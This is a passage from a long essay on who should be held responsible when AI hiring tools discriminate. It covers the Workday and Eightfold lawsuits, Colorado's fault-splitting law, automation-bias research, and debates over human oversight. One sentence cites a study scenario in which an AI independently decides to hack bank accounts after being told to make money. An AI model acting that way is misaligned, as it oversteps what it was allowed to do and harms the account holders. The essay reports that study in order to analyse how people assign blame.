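More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also says that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has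 yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday was in fact an employer's agent.

Workday now argues that the disputed features can't have caused the harm, because the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly describe rejections, whatever software the employer used. A useful test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert has not done this for age because the plaintiffs' data contain no ages.

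### California's rules on agents

California's Civil Rights Council has since adopted a version of the agent theory in its rules on automated decisions in employment, which took effect on 1 October 2025. The rules define an agent as anyone acting for an employer, directly or indirectly, to perform a function the employer traditionally performs, such as screening applicants, even if an automated system does some or all of the work. An agent also counts as an employer. The rules cover software even if it only helps a person decide, so a vendor can't avoid them by arguing that a recruiter makes the final choice.

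The rules also make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to the defence. This gives a vendor that wants credit for its tests some reason to disclose them, which it would not have if it could keep them privileged and lose nothing. The rules do not settle whether a company acts on the employer's behalf when it only licenses a program that the employer configures and runs. Courts will have to draw the same distinction that Judge Lin drew with the spreadsheet.

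### The credit-reporting suit against Eightfold

A second lawsuit avoids the question of agency. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. They sued in a California state court under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar state law. Despite its name, the federal act also covers reports that a company assembles about a person's character or other characteristics for use in hiring.

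The plaintiffs say Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside their applications, scores each person from zero to five on how likely they are to succeed in the job, and gives the score to employers without the applicants' knowledge. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or customers provide.

If the act applies, an employer must get the applicant's written permission before obtaining a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The company that compiles the reports must follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible, show people their files and investigate disputed entries. If the parser had misread an applicant's career break, she could find the error and have it corrected without having to prove discrimination.

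It is unclear whether a score counts as a report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Eightfold can argue that, much like a spreadsheet company, it supplies a tool employers use to evaluate their own applicants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in 2024 guidance that the act can cover algorithmic scores used in employment, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025.

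### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado passed a broad law on AI in consequential decisions in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, housing, loans and several other matters. It calls the vendor a developer and the employer a deployer.

Developers must give each deployer a description of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as they know them, its known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. They must also report material updates within a reasonable time. The supplier of a component such as a résumé parser counts as a developer if it intended the component for this kind of system, unless someone built it into one without the supplier's actual knowledge. Only the attorney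 general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

Section 6-1-1707 governs discrimination claims that the people affected can already bring under state law, and creates no new right to sue.

Clause 1 confirms that a developer or a deployer can be liable in such a suit if the software materially influenced the decision. Under clause 2, the court decides how much of the fault belongs to each, and the statute gives no formula for this. Clause 3 prevents anyone from using the section to assign part of the fault to the applicant where existing law would not.

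Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect the full amount from any one of the parties at fault. Clause 4 says that the section creates no such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". Colorado abolished joint liability for most injury claims in 1986, except when people deliberately pursue a common plan to commit a wrong. If courts apply the same rule to discrimination, each company will normally owe only its own share.

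Clause 5 protects vendors by making a developer liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for", and only if the tool materially influenced the unlawful decision. A use needs to fit only one of these terms. A vendor might write in its manual that nobody should reject applicants on the score alone, but promise on its sales pages that the tool will remove unsuitable applicants automatically. The sales pages would probably make automatic rejection a marketed use. Clause 6 keeps the deployer liable for its independent acts, including unapproved uses of a tool whose developer met its documentation duties.

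Clause 7 voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. It makes an exception for a developer that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the tool in an unapproved way. Both companies may still buy insurance. The clause rules out much of the indemnification that employers' lawyers recommend elsewhere. It also stops a vendor with a take-it-or-leave-it contract from passing its whole share of liability to a small employer. The clause refers only to Colorado's discrimination law, so an indemnity for federal claims may remain valid.

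Clauses 8 and 9 preserve other liability under state law and add that neither complying with the statute nor using software excuses breaking another law.

Suppose an applicant wins $200,000 in such a suit, and the court puts 70% of the fault on the employer and 30% on the vendor. Their shares are $140,000 and $60,000. If both can pay, the applicant gets everything under either rule. The rules differ when one of them is bankrupt:

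| Who can pay | Applicant receives if liability is several | Applicant receives if liability is joint and several |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Employer only | $140,000 | $200,000, all from the employer |
| Vendor only | $60,000 | $200,000, all from the vendor |

Under several liability, the applicant bears the risk that the employer or the vendor goes bankrupt. Joint liability can make a vendor with 30% of the fault pay for everything. That looks harsh, but the companies chose to do business with each other and could have checked each other's finances or insisted on insurance, while the applicant had no say in which vendor the employer used. Joint liability therefore seems fairer, provided that the company that pays can recover the other's share when the other is solvent.

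Colorado's rules do not bind an applicant who sues the employer under Title VII, which makes the employer fully liable for its unlawful practice. Applicants with a good federal claim may prefer to sue under Title VII when the vendor looks short of money.

### Why fault is hard to attribute

Dividing responsibility by relative fault assumes that a court can determine who contributed what. Sharma and Molamohammadi doubt this for hiring systems with several suppliers. They use the term "attribution convolution" for cases where a discriminatory outcome is visible but nobody can identify the component or decision that caused it. In "remediation convolution", the company with the legal duty to correct the problem lacks technical control over it. Suppliers may also pursue different ideas of fairness. For example, one might remove all mention of sex from its data while another tries to equalise selection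 rates, which requires knowing people's sex.

The parser example shows how difficult the arithmetic can be. Ten women reached the top 40 in Case A. Suppose experts rerun all 500 applications with a corrected parser, which no longer leaves a blank for an unusual career break, and 14 women reach the top 40. They then restore the old parser and change the ranking program to treat a blank as unknown instead of as no experience. Again 14 women reach the top 40, and with both repairs the number is still 14. Either repair alone adds the same four places for women as both together, so each supplier can truthfully say that the other's repair would have been enough.

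A court therefore can't arrive at a split such as 70/30 from causation alone. It would also have to ask who knew about the blanks, who warned whom, and whether anyone tested the parts together. Colorado's documentation duties would help answer these questions. If the parser's supplier had listed the blanks as a known limitation, whoever read that warning and ignored it would bear more of the fault.

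Rerunning the applications also requires the version of the software that originally ranked them. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that vendors may not keep earlier versions of their models and that employers may not log their settings. Colorado will require developers to keep version identifiers and lists of changes for at least three years. A version identifier shows which model ranked an applicant, but nobody can rerun the applications if the vendor has deleted that model.

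They wrote about Colorado's earlier act, so they did not assess these provisions. Their doubts are also a stronger objection to an exact split of responsibility than to vendor liability itself. Courts routinely assign rough percentages of fault after road accidents with several drivers, often on evidence that is no better.

### What vendors know about their customers' settings

Vendors object that they would have to answer for choices they never see. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features itself. The vendor in Case A cannot know that a recruiter stopped reading after 40 names.

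This is a good reason to hold the employer responsible for that choice. It is a weaker defence for the vendor's scoring method and default settings, which the vendor can test before selling the software. The vendor's ignorance also comes partly from its contracts. Workday acknowledged in court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features, and it did not dispute that it hosts the applicant data. Its contracts bar it from looking at confidential personal data except under a court order. A vendor could negotiate for enough access to run regular checks, although applicants may reasonably dislike one company studying the records of millions of people.

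### Each defendant blaming the other

Another worry is that sharing responsibility lets each company blame the other. If damages are $200,000 and each company is liable only for its own share of fault (several liability), a company saves $20,000 for every ten percentage points of fault it shifts to the other. The applicant has to wait while the companies' lawyers argue about settings and source code. Her position may be worse if she sued only one company, because Colorado's general rules on injury claims let a defendant blame a party that is not in the case.

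Supporters reply that employers and vendors already blame each other. Montgomery says that when an applicant is rejected, everyone in the chain can point "one step away". Bringing both companies into one case at least makes them argue over blame before a judge, and each has a motive to produce documents that damage the other. Colorado's act expressly preserves the rules for adding parties to a suit.

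In practice this reply works much better with joint liability, because the applicant could collect damages first and leave the two companies to argue about their shares. Under several liability, that argument delays her compensation and adds to her legal fees, even if she would have won against either company alone.

### Whether liability would deter useful tools

A vendor's potential liability grows with its number of customers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of one million applicants could claim at least $100 million without showing that anyone lost a job. A small company with a good product might not risk that liability. If only the largest vendors remained, more employers would use the same few tools, and one error would be more likely to affect the same person at many employers.

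Disparate-impact claims are less threatening than that because the remedies under Title VII are smaller. An employer that stops using software returns to human screening, which can also be biased and for which the employer alone is liable. The fear of liability may do the most damage by discouraging both vendors and employers from testing openly.

There is little sign so far that vendors' customers have been deterred. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a report by the résumé company MyPerfectResume that 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions about two years after the agent ruling. This is weak evidence because Workday has not yet lost the case.

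## The view that a named person should answer for each decision

Rules that divide damages between an employer and a vendor determine who pays, but they don't give a rejected applicant anyone to question. Some people therefore want every decision to have a named person who made it, can explain it and could have decided otherwise. Montgomery complains that the usual chain of software and approvals contains nobody "who will say the decision was theirs".

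One argument for this view is respect for the person affected. Someone who loses a job, or a chance at one, can reasonably ask why, and a good answer has to come from a person who weighed the decision. A statement the company issues afterwards may be written by a lawyer who never saw the application, and may have little to do with how the decision was made.

Explaining a decision to the person it affects can also expose mistakes. In Case B, the worker would have mentioned the lorries. Supporters also expect that a manager who knows this conversation is coming will want to check the figure first.

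Case A fits this view less well, because nobody weighed the 460 unread applications. Only the person who decided that reading 40 was enough could defend leaving the rest unread, and that person may not have been the recruiter.

### Explanation, discipline and personal liability

The named person's duties still have to be specified, and the least demanding is to explain the decision. The manager tells the worker what the decision was based on, answers questions, and reconsiders if the answers turn out to be bad. This takes the manager some time and may be embarrassing. Some statutes require employers to designate a reviewer or contact for roughly this purpose.

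Workplace discipline puts the manager's own pay, promotion or job at risk. This gives the manager a stronger reason to check the ranking or report, but the employer decides whom to punish and has its own interests to protect.

Personal liability means the worker can sue the manager. This could help if the employer has gone bankrupt, but few line managers could pay a large award, and the employer often ends up paying anyway. California, for example, generally requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur in doing their jobs.

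Someone can consistently want managers to explain every dismissal without wanting anyone to sue them over it. The argument from respect supports only the duty to explain. The case for discipline and lawsuits depends on the further claim that people won't be careful enough without them.

### When US law makes managers personally liable

Individual managers are mostly not personally liable under federal discrimination law. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western states held that employees are not personally liable for damages under Title VII or the age discrimination statute. Title VII exempts employers with fewer than 15 workers, and the court found it inconceivable that Congress would protect small businesses from these lawsuits but allow them against individual employees. Congress also capped damages at $50,000 to $300,000, depending on the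 employer's size, but set no figure for individuals. Other federal appeals courts have come to agree, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

Section 1981, the statute on race and contracts that Harper invoked against Sirius XM, is different because courts generally allow suits under it against managers who were personally involved in the discrimination. But it covers only intentional discrimination, so a recruiter who unthinkingly follows a racially skewed ranking is not liable under it.

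Managers may face a greater risk of personal liability under the Family and Medical Leave Act, whose definition of "employer" includes people who act in the employer's interest. In *Graziadio v. Culinary Institute of America* (2016), a payroll administrator lost her job in a dispute over leave she had taken to care for her sons. The federal appeals court in New York let her pursue a claim against the human resources director personally, because a jury could find that the director controlled her leave and her dismissal. A manager who dismisses people for low productivity scores could face a similar claim if the scores penalize protected leave.

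State and local laws vary on personal liability. In *Reno v. Baird* (1998), California's Supreme Court held that supervisors are not personally liable for discriminatory personnel decisions, although they can be liable for harassment. New York City's human rights law makes employees liable for their own discriminatory acts.

In most of the country, then, managers face some personal legal risk for prejudice but very little for carelessness. Any consequences for a manager who trusted a bad report will usually come from the employer.

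### The moral crumple zone

Blaming the person nearest to a failure can be unfair. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had only limited control over a technology takes the blame when it fails, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential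 commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane soon tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the correct action set off an alarm. The official report discussed the training and the warnings as well as the crew, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

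Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish argues that these operators received attention out of proportion to their control. None of them was blameless, and she doesn't claim otherwise. She is writing about public perceptions of blame and explicitly leaves legal liability aside.

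Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the recruiter in Case A sees a reading but not the condition behind it. A low score looks the same whether the applicant lacks experience or the parser left a field blank. If women complain, the employer can point to the recruiter's name beside each rejection. Montgomery calls the reviewer's position "agency without authority" and notes that the record shows an approval but not whether the reviewer had any practical alternative.

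The comparison has limits. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians could not tell that it had malfunctioned. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. A gap between men and women in a shortlist also emerges slowly, usually from statistics, and the recruiter sees no sign of a malfunction. The recruiter therefore seems more likely to be reprimanded privately than blamed publicly. The recruiter also had hours to open a 41st application, while the pilots of Flight 447 had little more than four minutes.

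### Authority, information, time and protection

Defenders of personal answerability can accept nearly all of this and reply that it shows when blaming a reviewer is fair. They can require that the reviewer have the authority to reach a different result, enough information to see that the output may be wrong, enough time to look, and protection from punishment for disagreeing. If any of these is missing, whoever withheld it should answer for what the reviewer couldn't do.

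| Condition | Recruiter in Case A | Line manager in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can open any application and put it forward | Can ignore the flag or give only a warning |
| Information | Sees the scores, but not the blank fields behind them | Can learn about the lorries by asking the worker |
| Time | Would need 23 hours to read the other 460 applications at three minutes each | Needs a few minutes |
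| Protection | Depends on whether the company penalises slow shortlists | Depends on whether superiors hold ignored flags against the manager |

The manager in Case B easily meets the first three conditions. Unless the warehouse punishes managers who question its reports, the manager should have to explain the dismissal and could fairly face discipline for it. The operations manager who chose the threshold should also answer for providing no way to record work away from the picking line.

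The recruiter should answer for choosing twelve interviewees from the 40 opened applications. Who should answer for the unopened ones depends on facts that the case doesn't give. A recruiter with 23 spare hours could have read them all, and one with a single spare hour could have checked 20 low-ranked applications and might have noticed some good people among them. The head of recruitment is the right person to name if he or she allowed only one afternoon for the whole task.

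When applied honestly, the test often moves responsibility to the more senior people who set workloads and targets. Protection for people who disagree is the condition that outsiders will find hardest to verify, since companies rarely write down that they dislike disagreement. The EU's directive on platform work explicitly protects overseers, but most recruiters and line managers have no comparable protection.

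### Whether having to justify a decision improves it

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people think more carefully when they must justify themselves. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and found that accountability could reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It encouraged self-critical thought mainly when people learned of it before making up their minds and did not know their audience's views. The audience also had to be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decisions. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock still held that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

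The review's distinction between process and outcome matters here. Process accountability would require the manager in Case B to show how the decision was made, including whether anyone had asked the worker, while outcome accountability would require the manager to show that the team's output had risen. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), people who expected to be judged on how they made decisions put less additional money into a failing product than those who expected to be judged on results. Outcomes are a particularly poor guide in hiring, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

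A loan experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School suggests that rewarding people for outcomes can discourage them from checking AI advice. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* reports that participants acting as lending officers often chose not to see why an AI system had flagged a borrower as risky, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or sex influenced the result. They skipped the explanation most often when their bonuses depended on repayment.

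*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a later review chapter, notes blind spots in the experiments that favour process accountability. Reviewers might just learn to write paragraphs that sound careful. Hall's (2015) review of research on accountability at work lists flawed performance evaluations among its harmful effects. In the study behind that example, by Richard Klimoski and Lawrence Inks (1990), people who expected to discuss a rating face to face moved it towards the worker's own opinion. Having to face the worker may make some managers more lenient without making them more accurate.

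The early research on accountability and software used simulated flights. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each monitored 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid, which missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. They knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. Even so, they overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

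In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants before a simulated flight that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who were not accountable to anyone. Supporters of naming a reviewer often rely on this result.

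The benefit of accountability was less clear among professionals. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, an experiment with airline pilots, imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat. Accountability removed the extra errors that came with a less reliable aid.

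A more recent experiment comes much closer to Case A. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs with the help of an AI dashboard. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages. The researchers told one group that European law required them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They warned another group that similar systems make errors and told them to check all relevant information.

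Participants who checked more chose better applicants. The warning increased checking, but the message about responsibility did not. This counts against the hopeful reading of the flight study, since participants knew before deciding that they would have to explain how they decided. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and no student stood to lose a job. The result suggests that a named reviewer needs to know how the tool goes wrong as well as who is responsible for the decision.

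Giving software a job title may also weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports on research by Emma Wiles and colleagues, who asked managers to check documents containing planted errors. Among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, those who believed an "AI employee" had produced the documents caught fewer errors than those who believed an AI tool had, and were 44% more likely to request further review. These differences appeared only in that group, and the label made no detectable difference across all the managers. One participant described colleagues who blamed an AI system called Kevin whenever something went wrong.

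### Whom people blame when a human works with AI

Elish drew the idea of the moral crumple zone from a few famous accidents. Experiments now offer more systematic evidence about whom people blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which about 1,800 people read about a bank team that had made an error with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Some were told that the team was two people, others that it was a person and an AI system. The scenarios did not indicate which member had made the error.

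Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave a person between 7 and about 14 points more when that person was paired with an AI rather than a human colleague. In the last experiment, participants judging someone else gave 64 points to the person paired with an AI and 55 to the person paired with a colleague. When participants imagined being that person, they gave themselves 56 and 45 points, respectively. In one experiment, participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in responsibility.

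The cases were hypothetical and the researchers did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four, in the direction Elish would expect. People in these experiments still assigned roughly a third or more of the responsibility to the AI. If a company's own investigators think the same way, they will assign part of the responsibility for a bad decision to a system that cannot explain itself or accept discipline.

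A reviewer who follows a recommendation is in a slightly different position from an equal member of a team. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior? (2025)*, participants judged people who had followed or defied advice to behave selfishly or generously. They held those who followed a human's advice less responsible than those who followed an AI's, but did not punish them less. The gap in responsibility was only 2.6 points out of 100 for generous behaviour. Blaming the software therefore seems to excuse a reviewer about as well as blaming a colleague, or slightly less well.

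People also consider who carried out the act when they assign blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)* describes scenarios in which one party gave an instruction to make money and the other independently decided to hack bank accounts. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. By analogy, they might blame the recruiter who sends the rejections more than the program that produced the ranking, although following a ranking is very different from hacking bank accounts.

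### When agreeing with the machine is easier to defend

A reviewer who fears blame may look for the decision that is easiest to justify, which can differ from the best one. Suppose the recruiter in Case A thinks that the applicant ranked 12th has a 30% chance of failing in the job, and that the applicant ranked 60th has a 20% chance. The 60th is the better choice. But suppose also that a failed hire brings twice as much blame if the recruiter went against the ranking:

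Expected blame for choosing the 12th = 0.30 × 1 = 0.30

Expected blame for choosing the 60th = 0.20 × 2 = 0.40

The recruiter risks less blame by hiring the worse candidate. With these chances of failure, this is true whenever a failed hire brings more than 1.5 times as much blame after overriding the ranking as after following it.

The best evidence that blame can be lopsided in this way comes from medicine. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting an AI system's advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the system recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate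 Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations.

In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study, 3 of 20 participants worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI tool, while 2 thought such tools could help them document and defend their decisions. These numbers are small, and participants who worried about overriding a tool might still override it.

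Recruiters seldom face a jury over a single rejection. They answer mostly to their managers, who may well have chosen the software. Recruiters can therefore guess what their audience wants to hear, which breaks one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that accountability could lead people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information. In *Reno v. Baird*, the California Supreme Court similarly feared that personal liability would push supervisors towards the decision they could most easily defend rather than the best lawful decision for the employer.

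If the software asks for a written reason only when a reviewer departs from the ranking, following it is quicker and safer for the reviewer. The employer could instead examine a random sample of decisions each month, including ones that followed the ranking, and ask the reviewer to justify each one from the application itself. A reviewer who accepted the top 40 applicants without scrutiny would then have as much to explain as one who picked the applicant ranked 60th.

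## The view that human review cannot carry the responsibility

Asking reviewers to justify their decisions helps only if they can tell when the software is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people mostly can't, and that laws relying on human review make bad tools look safe. Supporters of this view want employers to have a duty to show, before anyone uses a tool, that it works when its intended users operate it. Employers would also answer for the choice to adopt it.

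### From weak review to misplaced blame

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the software produces a particular prediction. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful". All depend on a person to catch the software's errors or to consider what it leaves out.

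Green's first premise is that people can't review algorithms reliably. Some of his evidence concerns automation bias, such as police in London judging facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. But people also make mistakes when they disagree with software. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green adds that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

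Suppose hiring software misjudges 15 of 100 applicants. A reviewer changes 20 of its judgements, correcting 5 mistakes but spoiling 15 judgements that were right:

Errors after review = 15 − 5 + 15 = 25

If all errors matter equally, review helps only when more than half of the reviewer's changes are corrections. A reviewer who changed judgements at random would be right 15% of the time, and that figure falls as the software improves.

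Some evidence counts against Green's view. He cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The warning in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues also made people check more. Green thinks better design could improve oversight, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. The premise holds if it means that nobody should assume review works, but it is too strong as a claim that review never works.

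The second premise is that ineffective oversight does harm, because it reassures people about tools they would otherwise question. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that is allowed only to support decisions judges would have reached anyway cannot improve those decisions.

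Oversight also moves blame down to junior staff. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers get. It praises the algorithm's precision but calls it a mere "second opinion" when critics object. This lets an agency take credit for the software's successes and blame its staff for the failures.

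Green therefore wants the agency to justify the tool first. The agency would have to ask how much individual judgement the decision needs, and whether tests show the algorithm to be accurate, fair and open to inspection. He would let software do most or all of the work when a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, and have people decide without it when the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show the algorithm improves their decisions. The experiments would start with members of the public, move on to the officials who will use the tool, and continue as monitoring after adoption. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

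Front-line staff would keep some responsibility under this scheme. How much would depend on whether the tool was suitable and whether it was reasonable to expect them to oversee it.

### What carries over to private employers

Green notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government. The premise about people's abilities applies easily there, and rankings make the problem worse because they can keep people from seeing some cases at all. A judge sees every defendant, but the recruiter in Case A never sees 460 of the applicants and so cannot override the software's ranking of them.

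The premise about blame applies only partly to private employers. Workday's statement that its customers keep full control of hiring resembles the Austrian agency's talk of a second opinion. But a recruiter's approval doesn't relieve the company of liability under Title VII, so it mostly shifts blame within the company and in public opinion. Green also objects that rigid rules deny people the individual treatment a government owes its citizens. That objection has a much weaker legal basis against private employers, who in most of the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason.

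A private employer could gather evidence before adopting a tool. The company in Case A might take several hundred old applications, have some recruiters shortlist from them with the ranking and others without it, and compare the results. The company has no record of how rejected applicants would have done, so it would need another way to decide which shortlist is better, such as the independent judgement of several experienced managers who had read every application in full.

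Green's model for public approval is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. That approach doesn't transfer to companies, because they have no electorate. A regulator or a company's own workers would have to take the council's place.

### Laux's proposal to build distrust into oversight

In 2023 Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepted much of Green's diagnosis and asked how to design oversight that assumes overseers may fail. He argued that democracies earn trust partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers are built on distrust of the people in office. He distinguished overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect, such as the recruiter in Case A, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeal panel. Either kind may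 lack the necessary skill or have bad incentives.

Laux proposed six principles. Institutions should justify their use of AI and their form of oversight, ideally with tests. They should rotate auditors, let groups make some decisions, and limit the power of any one oversight body. People should be able to challenge decisions and hold overseers to account, and the oversight should be transparent.

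Some of these principles conflict. Rotation makes it harder for an auditor to become dependent on a client, but each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning. Group decisions are no sure improvement either. If three reviewers each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, the chance that a majority is right is:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If each of three reviewers has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right falls to about 35%. If all three look at the same ranking first, they may well make the same mistake, which removes most of the benefit of having three. An employer that wants a panel to review dismissals should therefore show its members the evidence before the ranking.

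Laux wrote mainly about public bodies, but his principle of rotation is useful to employers too, since an auditor that the same vendor pays every year has an obvious reason to be lenient. Oversight depends on the workplace as well as the software. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a later paper on the European Union's main AI law, makes this point in criticising the law for focusing on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of automation bias.

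### Shared control through works councils and unions

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer with a works council already needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor conduct or performance. Employees can elect a council in workplaces with at least five staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The employer also needs the council's approval for guidelines on selecting people to hire or dismiss, and a 2021 amendment confirmed that this applies when AI helps to draw them up. The same amendment made it easier for councils to bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense.

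The best argument for this arrangement is that workers know things that managers and vendors don't. In Case B, pickers would know that supervisors sometimes send them to unload lorries. A works council could have insisted on a way to record that work before the software produced its first report. It would also have had some power to get its way, which an individual worker who complains after being dismissed usually lacks.

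Co-determination has gaps. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see how they used them. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a works council, although those that do tend to be larger. A council also represents current employees, so the applicants in Case A have no vote, and its members may prefer internal candidates.

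American labour law draws a similar line between employees and applicants. In two 1989 decisions on drug testing, the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer must bargain with its union before testing current employees (*Johnson-Bateman*), but not before testing applicants (*Star Tribune*). By analogy, a union could probably demand bargaining over the software in Case B, but not over the ranking in Case A. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union.

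In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation, for a directive on algorithmic management. Parliament wanted employers to inform workers and consult their representatives about such systems, and a person to make decisions on matters such as dismissal and pay. It treated collective control as an addition to human decisions, whereas Green would sometimes let it replace them. Earlier that month the Commission had begun consulting unions and employers on a planned Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the subjects.

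### Colorado's 2024 Act and the reasons for replacing it

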